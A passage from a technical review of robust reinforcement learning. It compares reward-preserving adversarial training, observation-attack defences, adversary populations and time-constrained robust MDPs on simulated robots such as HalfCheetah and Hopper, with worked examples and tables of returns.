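At the windy fork, this limit allows attacks that a reward-preserving limit forbids. A west wind makes the bridge worthless, but the detour is still worth 8, so the environment is feasible for any λ up to 8. The adversary can then attack the bridge with full force and teach the agent to avoid it. If the bridge were the only way to the goal, the environment with the same wind would be infeasible for any λ above 0. This is close to what Schott and colleagues want from attacks on a bridge, but their limit preserves the value of crossing even when the agent has a good alternative.

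A limit on the whole environment guarantees nothing once a run has gone off course. An environment is still feasible as long as some policy can avoid being pushed, even if every push leaves the agent in a hopeless position. An agent trained in such an environment may get little practice at recovering. A limit at every state and action also applies after a push.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also restricts the adversary to feasible environments, but its agent's only objective is to stay safe. If every policy crashes, as in the paper's example of a car that starts at high speed in an extreme snowstorm, all policies are equally good in the worst case and the agent might as well do nothing. The method learns which conditions are feasible while it trains the policy. This is difficult because, although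 a safe run proves that the conditions are feasible, a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. On difficult starting conditions, the method's policies stayed safe in over 50 percent more cases than those of the best existing method. Since these agents have no task besides safety, the result provides little evidence about global robustness.

### Computing the attacks

Checking directly which attacks are reward-preserving would mean solving a new planning problem for every candidate. For small environments with known rules, Schott and colleagues instead adjust the attack magnitude separately for each state and action:

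1. Compute the nominal and worst-case values, and from them the interpolated value for every state and action.
2. Set every Q(*s*, *a*) to zero and every magnitude η(*s*, *a*) to the maximum.
3. For each state and action, find the worst transition probabilities within η(*s*, *a*) and the value they lead to.
4. If that value is below the interpolated value, the attack is too strong, so reduce η(*s*, *a*) a little. Otherwise increase it a little.
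5. Move Q(*s*, *a*) part of the way towards the value from step 3, and repeat from there.

The algorithm runs on two timescales. Its updates to the Q-values and the magnitudes both shrink over time, but the magnitude updates shrink faster. In round *k*, for example, Q could move a fraction *k*^−0.6 of the way to its target while the magnitudes change by *k*^−0.9. In round 1,000, these are about 0.016 and 0.002. The magnitudes soon change so slowly that the Q-values can settle as if the magnitudes were fixed.

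Schott and colleagues argue that the algorithm converges to a locally stable equilibrium, a combination of values and magnitudes to which it returns after a small change, and that this equilibrium satisfies the reward-preserving limits. They do not claim that the algorithm finds the best possible solution.

The general theory supports only part of this claim. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) restates the classical theorem, which requires the fast process to have a single stable equilibrium whenever the slow one is held fixed. That condition holds here because robust value iteration with fixed magnitudes has exactly one solution. The theorem also requires the slow process to have a single equilibrium that it reaches from any starting point, which Schott and colleagues do not establish. Without this second condition, Borkar proves only that the slow process approaches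 a certain type of invariant set, which may contain cycles. The theorem also assumes that updates vary smoothly, but step 4 jumps between an increase and a decrease.

A stable result can also violate the limits, because step 4 compares each value only with its own interpolated value. At the fork with α = 0.6, the algorithm would settle on 6 for the bridge and 7.2 for the detour. The safe step before the fork would then be worth 7.2, but the definition requires 8.4. The algorithm would keep reducing the attack on that step, which wouldn't help because the harm happens later. The agent would take the detour, whereas under the strict definition it would cross the bridge. In this example, the simple threshold of 0.75 therefore fits the algorithm better than it fits the definition.

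### The gridworld with α = 0.3

When Schott and colleagues ran the algorithm with α = 0.3 on the gridworld where robust value iteration had avoided the path to the goal, the agent reached the goal.

The earlier corridor shows how such a small α can be enough. Far from the goal, a worst-case planner would stay put, which is worth 0. A single step forward has a one-in-four risk of the deadly cell and is otherwise worth 0, so its worst-case value is 0.75 × 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Its nominal value is 1, the value of the goal. With α = 0.3, the interpolated value is 0.7 × (−0.25) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.125. Moving forward is then better than staying put permanently, as it is for any α above 0.2.

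The gridworld result is evidence that the limit can prevent an over-conservative policy. It is weaker evidence of global robustness, because Schott and colleagues report that the agent reached the goal but do not discuss whether its path was safer than the ordinary planner's. An agent that walked right beside the black cells would have reached the goal too. Schott and colleagues also show only one value of α.

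### Choosing α and the uncertainty set

At a single decision, raising α can have the same effect as shrinking the uncertainty set. In the earlier gust example, the detour was always worth 8, and the bridge was worth 10 − 5*g* if the adversary could choose any gust probability up to *g*. With nominally calm weather and a reward-preserving limit, the bridge is worth 10 − 5(1 − α)*g*. An adversary with *g* = 100 percent and α = 0.5 therefore lowers the bridge's value to 7.5, the same as an unrestricted adversary with *g* = 50 percent, and the agent takes the detour in both cases.

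The difference appears over a longer run. A smaller uncertainty set weakens the adversary everywhere, including on open ground, where strong disturbances may help training. Raising α weakens it mainly where it could do the most damage.

The size and shape of the uncertainty set determine the worst-case gain, *G*. In the Wasserstein ball used for the gridworld, the cost of diverting the agent grows with the square of the distance. Suppose the nearest deadly cell is one cell away on the bridge and three cells away on the detour. The chance that the adversary can divert the agent straight into it at a given step is then:

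| Attack magnitude η, in cells | On the bridge | On the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% |
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

At η = 1 the bridge is much more dangerous than the detour, so the agent has a reason to switch. At η = 3 it no longer has this reason, whatever the value of α. If η is very small, the bridge's danger may not outweigh its nominal advantage. Schott and colleagues therefore recommend a set in which the routes' worst-case values differ by about as much as their nominal values.

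One setting may therefore not teach an agent both to recover from disturbances and to avoid risky routes. A large uncertainty set lets the adversary attack strongly in many places while the agent keeps to its nominal route, but it can remove the incentive to choose a safer one. A medium-sized set with a low α provides that incentive, but an agent that takes the detour gets no practice at keeping its balance on the bridge. With α = 0.9, the agent at the windy fork crosses the bridge, but the adversary can take away at most a tenth of the bridge's value, so the agent practises only against mild disturbances. An engineer who wants both abilities could use the medium-sized set and start some training runs in the middle of the bridge.

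## Simulated runners with falsified sensor readings

Schott and colleagues could compute every value in the gridworld because it was small. A running robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so a table cannot hold a value for every state, and the researchers used neural networks instead. They tested this version of reward-preserving training on HalfCheetah, a standard simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. It has 17 sensor readings and six motors. Its reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and a fall does not end the run. The adversary makes an observation attack on the sensor readings at every step.

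### Choosing the direction and size of an attack

An attack on the readings has a direction, which determines how much each reading shifts relative to the others, and a magnitude η, the length of the combined shift. Schott and colleagues take the direction from a known type of attack and adapt only the magnitude. The adversary can then attack strongly where the robot runs steadily and weakly where a wrong movement would lose most of the return.

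The attack uses the agent's own networks to choose the direction in which to shift the readings. The agent has an actor, which chooses an action from the readings, and a critic, which estimates that action's Q-value. The attack finds the direction in which a small change to the actor's readings would lower the critic's estimate fastest, while the critic still receives the true readings. It then shifts the actor's readings by η in that direction. Since Q-values include later rewards, the attack favours actions that do lasting harm.

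Choosing the magnitude is harder because the definition of a reward-preserving attack refers to the best policy for that attack, which nobody knows for a task of this size. Schott and colleagues instead use a reference policy, a copy of the agent whose parameters move a tenth of the way towards the agent's current ones after each training cycle. The attack must preserve the share α of the value at stake for the reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than the one on the gridworld because it depends on what a recent version of the agent can do rather than on the best possible policy.

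Two additional critics estimate the reference policy's values:

- The static critic assumes that every attack in the rest of the run has the same magnitude. At magnitude 0 it gives the nominal value, and at the maximum magnitude it gives the worst-case value.
- The dynamic critic assumes that the current attack has magnitude η and that all later attacks are reward-preserving.

At each step, the algorithm interpolates between the static critic's two values. It then tries 40 magnitudes, starting at the maximum of 0.3, with each a quarter smaller than the last. The cap is the largest magnitude that keeps the dynamic critic's estimate at or above the interpolated value. Suppose the static critic gives 100 without an attack and 20 at full strength. With α = 0.6, the interpolated value is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68. If the dynamic critic estimates 60 at magnitude 0.3, 66 at 0.225 and 70 at 0.169,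 the cap is 0.169.

The caps depend on the critics' accuracy. As the agent improves, it reaches states that the critics have rarely been trained on, and their estimates there may be wrong. Schott and colleagues warn that the attacks can then disappear or jump to the maximum, and that the agent may lose its robustness or even its ability to run. They therefore keep training the critics throughout, giving a recorded step more weight if the reference policy was more likely than the agent to take the same action.

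### Training and results

Schott and colleagues first trained an agent for 20 million steps without attacks, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that encourages varied actions. They then fine-tuned it under attack for 30 million steps, repeating each setting with three random seeds. They tested each saved version of the agent in 20 episodes and smoothed the results over the last five versions. In the final tests, they used attack magnitudes from 0 to 0.2, each held constant across steps.

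As a check, they attacked an agent that was no longer learning. Lower values of α led to larger attacks and lower returns, as intended. In the full training, agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the whole range of test magnitudes, and those trained with α = 0.6 did best.

They compared this agent with two simpler kinds of adversarial training. Agents trained against attacks of constant magnitude did well near that magnitude but not against much weaker or stronger attacks. Agents trained against magnitudes drawn uniformly between zero and a limit coped with a wider range, but their returns were lower than those of the α = 0.6 agent, both with and without attacks. The paper shows these returns only in graphs.

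Two other attack methods, one using random directions, gave similar results. At some attack magnitudes, a baseline suited to exactly those conditions did slightly better than the reward-preserving agent, but that baseline did worse without attacks or under stronger ones.

These tests measure one part of local robustness, the ability to keep working under constant interference. They don't measure how quickly the robot recovers after a single disturbance, and they don't measure route choice, because the track is flat and has no hazards. Schott and colleagues left dynamics attacks on neural-network agents to future work.

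### Mild attacks as a possible explanation

The agent in training mostly faces attacks far below the cap. To give the critics examples of many magnitudes, the algorithm draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common. The chance of drawing a magnitude above *x* is

0.01^(*x*/cap)

so 1 percent of attacks exceed the cap. The mean is the cap divided by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 22 percent of the cap. Even where the cap has its highest value of 0.3, the average attack is only 0.065. The algorithm reduces any draw above 0.5 to 0.5, but at this cap such a draw comes up only about once in 2,000 steps.

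The agent might therefore have done well simply because its training was milder. The table compares some possible distributions of magnitudes:

| Distribution in training | Mean | Share below 0.05 | Share above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, cap 0.3 | 0.065 | 54% | 5% |
| Exponential, cap 0.1 | 0.022 | 90% | 0.01% |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 17% | 33% |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.13 | 0.065 | 38% | 0% |

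The baselines partly address this objection. Schott and colleagues tried several constant attack magnitudes and several limits for the uniform distribution, so some baselines also trained against weak attacks. If only the average strength of the attacks mattered, a well-chosen baseline should have matched the reward-preserving agent.

But the baselines do not control for the shape of the distribution. An exponential distribution combines many weak attacks with a few very strong ones, while a uniform distribution with the same mean has no strong ones. The rare strong attacks may matter, since Schott and colleagues found that allowing magnitudes above 0.3 helped. No baseline agent trains against exponentially distributed magnitudes with the same cap in every state. If such an agent did equally well, adapting the attack to the state would be unnecessary.

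Schott and colleagues also tuned three settings for their own method (α, the maximum magnitude and the clipping limit) but only one for each baseline. With three seeds per combination, the best result from a larger search can look better partly by luck. The experiment is good evidence that the complete training method works on this task, but weaker evidence that it works because it adapts to the state.

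### Smooth policies and learned attackers

Other researchers had already developed two main defences against falsified readings. One makes the policy smooth, so that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the action. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial method (SA), which adds a training penalty that grows with the largest change in behaviour a permitted false reading can cause. They also proved that the size of this change limits how much an attack can reduce the return, as Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*.

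Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected a constant in this result. Their version is

nominal return − worst-case return ≤ 2*R*/(1 − γ)² × *D*

Here *R* is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. *D* measures how much the worst false readings change the probabilities of the agent's actions, averaged over states. It is 0 if the probabilities don't change and 1 if the agent's actions become completely different.

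The bound supports making policies smooth, but it is very loose. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of *D* is 20,000, although no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if *D* is below 1 percent. A policy can also be too smooth. One that always takes the same action has *D* = 0 and loses no return under attack, but it can't run. Engineers have usually chosen the weight of the penalty by trial and error.

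The other defence trains the agent against a learned adversary. In 2021, Zhang's group trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the agent lost reward. The agent and the adversary learned in turns, so the agent practised against attacks planned several steps ahead. In PA-AD, a 2022 refinement, the adversary only has to choose a harmful action, and a gradient step then finds false readings that lead the agent to take it.

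Training the agent and adversary in turns needs about twice as many simulator steps. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by using one critic for both. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so its value function is also the negative of the agent's.

They also describe a case in which smoothness is not enough. An agent has to cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The short bridge may be better in clear weather, but the long one may be better in heavy fog. A smooth policy may still take the short bridge in fog, so training also has to account for long-term consequences. Researchers can therefore also use observation attacks to study global robustness, as long as the environment offers more than one route.

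### When the best policy is already robust

The example of the bridges in fog also shows that robustness can involve an unavoidable trade-off. Suppose the narrow bridge is worth 10 points in clear weather and the wide one 8, and an agent in fog always falls off the narrow one. If the agent can't tell whether its readings are false, it has to choose the same bridge in both conditions. A policy that is safe in fog therefore gives up 2 points in clear weather, however well an engineer trains it.

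In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that such cases are rare. They consider tasks with a finite number of actions and assume that no permitted false reading changes which action is best. The optimal policy is then also robust, because the best action for the state the adversary shows the agent is also the best action for the true state. The policy therefore earns its full nominal return despite the attack.

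This assumption is strong. If the states form a continuous space without gaps, a chain of small steps connects any state to any other. If no small step changes the best action, the same action must be best everywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues accept that exceptions occur near ties between actions and near sudden jumps in value, but argue that they make up a tiny part of a complex task's state space.

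A small part of the state space can still matter if the agent spends much of its time there. On a bridge, the best action changes at the middle from a step to the right to a step to the left, and a careful agent stays close to the middle. If the adversary can falsify the agent's position by up to 10 centimetres, it can make the agent step the wrong way anywhere within 10 centimetres of the middle, but not farther out. This does little harm on a bridge 2 metres wide, but on one 15 centimetres wide the adversary can steer the agent over the edge. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on the size of the attack relative to the room for error.

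A year later, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built the assumption into the definition of the adversary, which may now use only false readings that leave the best action unchanged. Any such task then has a policy that is both optimal and robust, but a faulty sensor is not limited to such readings. The theory also still assumes a finite number of actions. HalfCheetah's motor forces vary continuously, so the best forces will usually change slightly with every change in the true state, and the theorem does not apply.

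Ordinary training produces fragile agents even if the optimal policy it aims for is robust. According to the 2024 paper, this happens because ordinary training makes the average error of the Q-values small, and the average can be small even when the errors in a few states are large. For example, a line of states of length 1 might have 50 evenly spaced faults, each 0.0001 wide, in which the agent picks the wrong action. Only 0.5 percent of states are faulty, so the agent rarely makes a mistake without an attack. But every state is within 0.01 of a fault, so an adversary that can shift the readings by 0.01 can cause a mistake anywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose reducing the largest error instead of the average one.

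### A cost caused by training

A trade-off can also arise when a policy with both qualities exists but training fails to find it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that this happens in practice. They compare standard policy optimisation, which improves the nominal return in small steps, with adversarially robust policy optimisation, which does the same for the worst-case return. They restrict the adversary to readings that leave the best action unchanged, so in theory the same policy is best for both.

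They proved that both methods approach a stationary point, a policy that no small change improves, though it may not be the best policy overall. In their experiments, standard training usually produced policies that had high nominal returns but failed under attack, while robust training usually produced policies that resisted attacks but had low nominal returns.

Their explanation is that the adversary makes the optimisation landscape more rugged. This landscape assigns a height to every possible policy, namely the return that training tries to increase. Suppose training has to pass from policy A through policy B to reach policy C, with these made-up returns:

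| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 |
| B | 75 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 80 |

Standard training moves from policy A to B to C. Robust training stops at A because moving towards B lowers the worst-case return, even though C has a higher return than A both with and without the adversary. The worst-case return dips at policies like B because the strongest adversary lowers the value of fragile policies much more than that of robust ones. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies ended up at a poor stationary point.

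To reduce this problem, Li, Lv and colleagues use a weaker adversary in a bilevel method, in which one optimisation problem contains another. In the inner problem, the adversary looks for the false readings that most change the agent's action probabilities, rather than those that most reduce its return. In the outer problem, the agent maximises its return under these readings. The full method also includes the standard training objective.

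They tested it on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and the four-legged Ant. For each method in the main comparison, they trained 17 agents and reported the median. The worst-case figures are the lowest returns under six types of attack, two of which used attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

| Robot | Standard: nominal | Standard: worst case | Robust: nominal | Robust: worst case | Bilevel: nominal | Bilevel: worst case |
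|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, robust training reduced the nominal return by 72 percent. Most of this loss was avoidable, since the bilevel method found a policy whose nominal return was more than three times as high and whose worst-case return was almost three times as high. So for these robots, a large drop in nominal performance is mainly a sign of poor training.

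Li, Lv and colleagues also tested the weaker adversary and the standard objective separately on HalfCheetah. Adding the standard objective to ordinary robust training raised the nominal return to 4,997, but the worst-case return stayed at 1,086. The weaker adversary alone gave a nominal return of about 3,600 and a worst-case return of about 3,300. The standard objective thus restored most of the nominal performance, while the weaker adversary provided most of the robustness. Compared with the weaker adversary alone, using both raised the nominal return by about 1,200 and lowered the worst-case return by about 150, a small trade-off.

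These results do not show that a policy can be made robust without losing return. The bilevel method's nominal returns were 4 percent below those of standard training on HalfCheetah and 7 percent below on Ant, although differences of this size could be chance. On Hopper and Walker2d they were higher, but standard training may have fallen short of the best possible nominal return. Also, a policy that is both optimal and robust in the sense of the theory would lose nothing under attack. The bilevel policies lost 34 percent of their return on HalfCheetah and 64 percent on Hopper, so either they are far from the best policy, or attacks of this size change which action is best.

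### Returns against thousands of attackers

A policy can also seem robust because its attackers are weak. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 versions of the PA-AD attacker, each with different settings, against each of six defences. The settings that produced the strongest attackers mostly differed from one defence to another. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200 attackers, which may have been too few to find a policy's weaknesses.

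In this paper and in their work on smoothness penalties, both from September 2026, Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers. This takes about 1,400 hours of processor time per policy, which helps explain why others have used fewer. The two papers share some results, so they are not independent evidence. Besides SA, they cover these methods:

- Radial trains the agent as if false readings made good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible.
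- WocaR uses an extra network to estimate each action's worst-case value. Andam and colleagues tested it with and without the SA penalty.
- SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the agent in turns with a learned attacker, which in PA-ATLA is of the PA-AD type.
- Advis estimates the worst-case return from ordinary training runs by giving more weight to those that an attack would make more likely.
- RaC-SA and RaC-Radial set a limit on the return that an attack may take away, and strengthen the penalty during training whenever the estimated loss exceeds it.

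The table gives each method's nominal return, followed by its lowest return against the three types of learned attacker:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
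| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

These numbers are not comparable with those of Li, Lv and colleagues. For example, SA's worst return on HalfCheetah is 3,796 here but 1,443 in their paper. Andam and colleagues used newer versions of the simulated robots and reported the best agent from a search over many settings, while Li, Lv and colleagues reported the median of 17 agents.

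The scores may also be too favourable. Andam and colleagues used the same attackers to select the best agent and to score it. They also averaged only the middle half of the episodes, so a policy that fails in one run out of five could still get a perfect score. This may matter for RaC-Radial on Walker2d, where returns under one type of attack had a standard deviation of about 2,000 and the score was 4,849.

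Schott and colleagues did not test their agents against learned attackers, and their attacks may also have been smaller. Andam and colleagues let each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings shift by up to 0.15, for a combined shift of up to about 0.62. The largest attack Schott and colleagues tested had a magnitude of 0.2, though the two groups may have scaled the readings differently. It is therefore unclear how well reward-preserving training would do on this benchmark.

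On all three robots, the policy with the best worst-case return had a lower nominal return than the policy that performed best without attacks. It was 16 percent lower on HalfCheetah, 27 percent on Hopper and 13 percent on Walker2d. Neither table of returns includes a standard agent without a defence, so the full loss of nominal return from robustness could be larger.

At least one result in these papers suggests that training is the problem. When Andam and colleagues limited the loss of return under attack to 10 percent, RaC-Radial scored only 888 on HalfCheetah under one type of attack, compared with 4,680 at a limit of 20 percent. Yet a good policy within the 10 percent limit exists, since the RaC-SA policy in the table lost less than 4 percent with a network of the same size. RaC-Radial did not find such a policy, possibly because its upper bound on the loss can be much larger than the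 actual loss.

Hopper is the task most likely to have an inherent trade-off between nominal and worst-case return. None of the nine policies kept more than about 60 percent of its nominal return when the readings were falsified, and the two with the best worst-case returns had among the lowest nominal returns. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so one badly timed action can lose the rest of the return, as on a narrow bridge, whereas HalfCheetah can stumble and keep going. But nobody has computed the best possible worst-case return for Hopper, so a better training method might still close much of the gap.

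## Simulated robots whose physics an adversary changes

Researchers also use simulated robots like HalfCheetah to study dynamics attacks, such as pushes or changes in mass and friction. Much of this research builds on *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which trained a second learner to push the robot while the robot learned to move.

Their starting point was that an error in a simulator acts on a robot like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is similar to something pushing against the robot's feet. A policy that withstands all pushes should therefore also cope with the wrong friction or mass. Nobody can try every possible push, so the second learner searches for harmful ones. Its reward is the negative of the robot's reward, and the two train in turn:

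1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the robot against it.
2. Hold the robot fixed and train the adversary against it.
3. Repeat until neither changes much.

The adversary pushes Hopper on its foot, Walker2d on both feet, and HalfCheetah on the torso and both feet. It observes the robot's state at every step, so it can time its pushes. Another task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the trained adversary pushes in the direction of travel, and the pole falls unless the cart speeds up further. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

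Without disturbances, RARL policies performed about as well as ordinary ones or better. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary policy, and 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,418. On Hopper and a swimming robot, it scored about 1 percent less. Pinto and colleagues then froze the policies and trained a new adversary against each one. The RARL policies kept more of their return, and they also did better when the torso mass or the friction changed. The paper shows these results only in graphs.

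### Overfitting to a single adversary

A robot that trains against one adversary may learn to counter only the disturbances that adversary tends to apply. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate this with a robot that walks east while the adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's choices hardly helps. The robot can still lean if there is little noise, and the gusts cancel out on average if there is a lot. In both cases, the robot doesn't learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

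Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. If the robot leans north, an adversary that blows wind from the south earns a high reward, so the adversaries tend to diverge. They also differ because they start from different random networks and learn from noisy estimates of how to improve.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and swapped the adversaries between runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained with three adversaries did well against nearly all of them. A policy's return at the end of training can therefore greatly overstate its robustness.

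They also tested the robots on eight unfamiliar settings each, in which they multiplied the friction of some body parts by a high factor and that of the others by a low one. The table gives the average return over ten seeds:

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
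| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

A population of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, somewhat on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. On Hopper, returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three and then tended to fall, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary got a smaller share as more were added.

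The last row shows domain randomisation, which draws a random mass and friction for each episode instead of using an adversary. It did best on two robots but failed on HalfCheetah, where the policy specialised in low friction and did worse at higher friction. Domain randomisation did well on HalfCheetah after Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range, so the method depends on choosing that range well.

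Vinitsky and colleagues found less benefit from a single adversary than Pinto and colleagues did in 2017. Vinitsky's adversary altered the robot's motor commands instead of pushing its body, and his team suggests that the carefully chosen contact points in Pinto's experiments may explain the difference.

### How fast the disturbance may change

Adversaries also differ in how often they may change the disturbance. Suppose the grip of the ground ranges from 0 to 1, and an agent crossing the bridge falls off if the grip drops below 0.5. An agent that takes the bridge reaches it after 20 steps and needs 10 more to cross. The detour is safe at any grip.

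- **A new setting at every step.** The adversary can leave the ground normal until the agent is on the bridge and then turn it to ice. The agent gets no warning, so the only safe plan is never to cross.
- **One setting per episode.** The approach is exactly as slippery as the bridge. An agent that can feel the grip can cross when it is good and take the detour when it is poor.
- **A slowly drifting setting.** Suppose the grip starts at 1 and can change by at most 0.02 per step. It could fall to 0.4 by the end of the bridge. An agent that measures at least 0.7 on arrival can still cross safely, because the grip can drop by only 0.2 on the way over.

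Sudden changes are the most useful for teaching recovery, because the agent has to regain its balance without having prepared. The other two adversaries give the agent a reason to choose its route according to the conditions, if it can sense them. A drifting adversary can also make the bridge the better route. If the detour took 60 steps and also became dangerous below 0.5, the adversary would have more time to make that route slippery.

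Schott and colleagues make the related argument that, in training, an adversary that acts at every step can drive the agent into states from which it can't recover, so that it learns little. An adversary that chooses one setting per episode usually leaves the task solvable, but it may miss weaknesses that appear only when a disturbance comes at the wrong moment. These arguments concern what an agent should learn from each adversary, but the experiments on simulated robots measured returns, and none measured recovery or route choice separately.

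### Time-constrained robust MDPs

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, studied the drifting adversary. They describe the physics by a list of parameters, ψ, such as the friction of the ground and the mass of the torso. The adversary may change ψ at every step, but only a little:

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ *L*

Rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose independently for every state and action, would allow a robot's mass to double from one step to the next. The limit *L* rules this out. It also makes the worst case depend on the current value of ψ, so the planner needs a value for every combination of state and parameters:

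V(*s*, ψ) ← max over *a* of min over *b* of [reward + γ × expected V(*s′*, ψ + *b*)]

Here *b* is the adversary's change to ψ, with a size of at most *L*. Zouitine and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction, so it converges to a single solution, as robust value iteration does. The resulting policy needs to know ψ, which real robots often can't measure directly. There are therefore three variants:

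- **Oracle-TC** observes the state and the true value of ψ. The convergence proof applies only to this variant.
- **Stacked-TC** observes the current state and the previous state and action. These contain clues about ψ, since a heavy robot accelerates less than a light one in response to the same command.
- **Vanilla TC** observes only the current state. There may then be no single best policy, because the same state can call for different actions at different values of ψ.

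For the last two variants, Zouitine and colleagues prove only that the worst-case return changes gradually. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, *t* steps of drift change it by at most

*t* × [γ*L*_P/(1 − γ)² + *L*_r/(1 − γ)]

where *L*_P and *L*_r limit how much the transition probabilities and rewards can change per step. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of *L*_P is 9,900, although the return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the drift is extremely slow.

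The experiments used five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with three adjustable parameters. For HalfCheetah, these were friction (from 0.1 to 4, normally 0.4), torso mass (0.1 to 7, normally 6.36) and the mass of the back thigh (0.1 to 3, normally 1.53). Zouitine and colleagues rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1 and set *L* to 0.001. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the adversary needs a whole episode to move one parameter from one end of its range to the other.

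They applied the limit to two existing methods, RARL and M2TD3. In this version of RARL, the adversary changes the parameters instead of applying forces. M2TD3, a 2022 method, searches for the parameter values under which the policy performs worst. Schott and colleagues class M2TD3 with the methods that choose one setting per episode.

### Average and worst-case returns

After training, Zouitine and colleagues tested every policy on 1,000 fixed combinations of three parameters, with ten values for each parameter. The table gives the average return over all combinations, followed by the return on the worst one. Each figure is a mean over ten seeds. TD3 is a standard learning algorithm, here trained only under normal conditions. The two TC rows show vanilla TC.

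| Training | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 / −124 | 2,351 / −546 | 733 / 69 | 100,533 / 64,577 | 2,965 / 114 |
| Domain randomisation | 7,501 / 20 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 1,688 / 245 | 110,940 / 64,887 | 4,611 / 1,318 |
| RARL | 4,651 / 960 | 207 / −212 | 276 / 170 | 104,765 / 67,822 | 2,493 / 360 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 1,193 / 274 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 4,311 / 2,214 |
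| TC-RARL | 7,559 / 209 | 6,093 / 1,739 | 1,558 / 376 | 108,636 / 74,841 | 4,325 / 1,514 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 7,367 / −271 | 8,468 / 3,287 | 2,757 / 333 | 130,305 / 73,428 | 5,071 / 2,604 |

Limiting the drift raised the average return of both methods on all five robots. The gain was largest for RARL on HalfCheetah, where the unrestricted adversary had left the policy far worse than one trained without an adversary.

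On Ant, the less conservative training lowered the worst return from 2,323 to −271 for M2TD3 and from 960 to 209 for RARL. On the other four robots the worst return rose for both methods, but M2TD3's improvement is clear only on HalfCheetah, because its results on the other three varied too much between seeds. The loss on Ant is not visible in the paper's combined score, which averages the five robots and gives TC-M2TD3 1.02 and M2TD3 1.00. One possible reason for the loss is that a slowly drifting adversary rarely reaches the most extreme combinations during training.

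Knowing ψ didn't protect against the worst case either. Oracle-TC applied to M2TD3 had a higher average return than vanilla TC on four of the five robots, but on Walker its worst return was 711, compared with 2,604 for vanilla TC.

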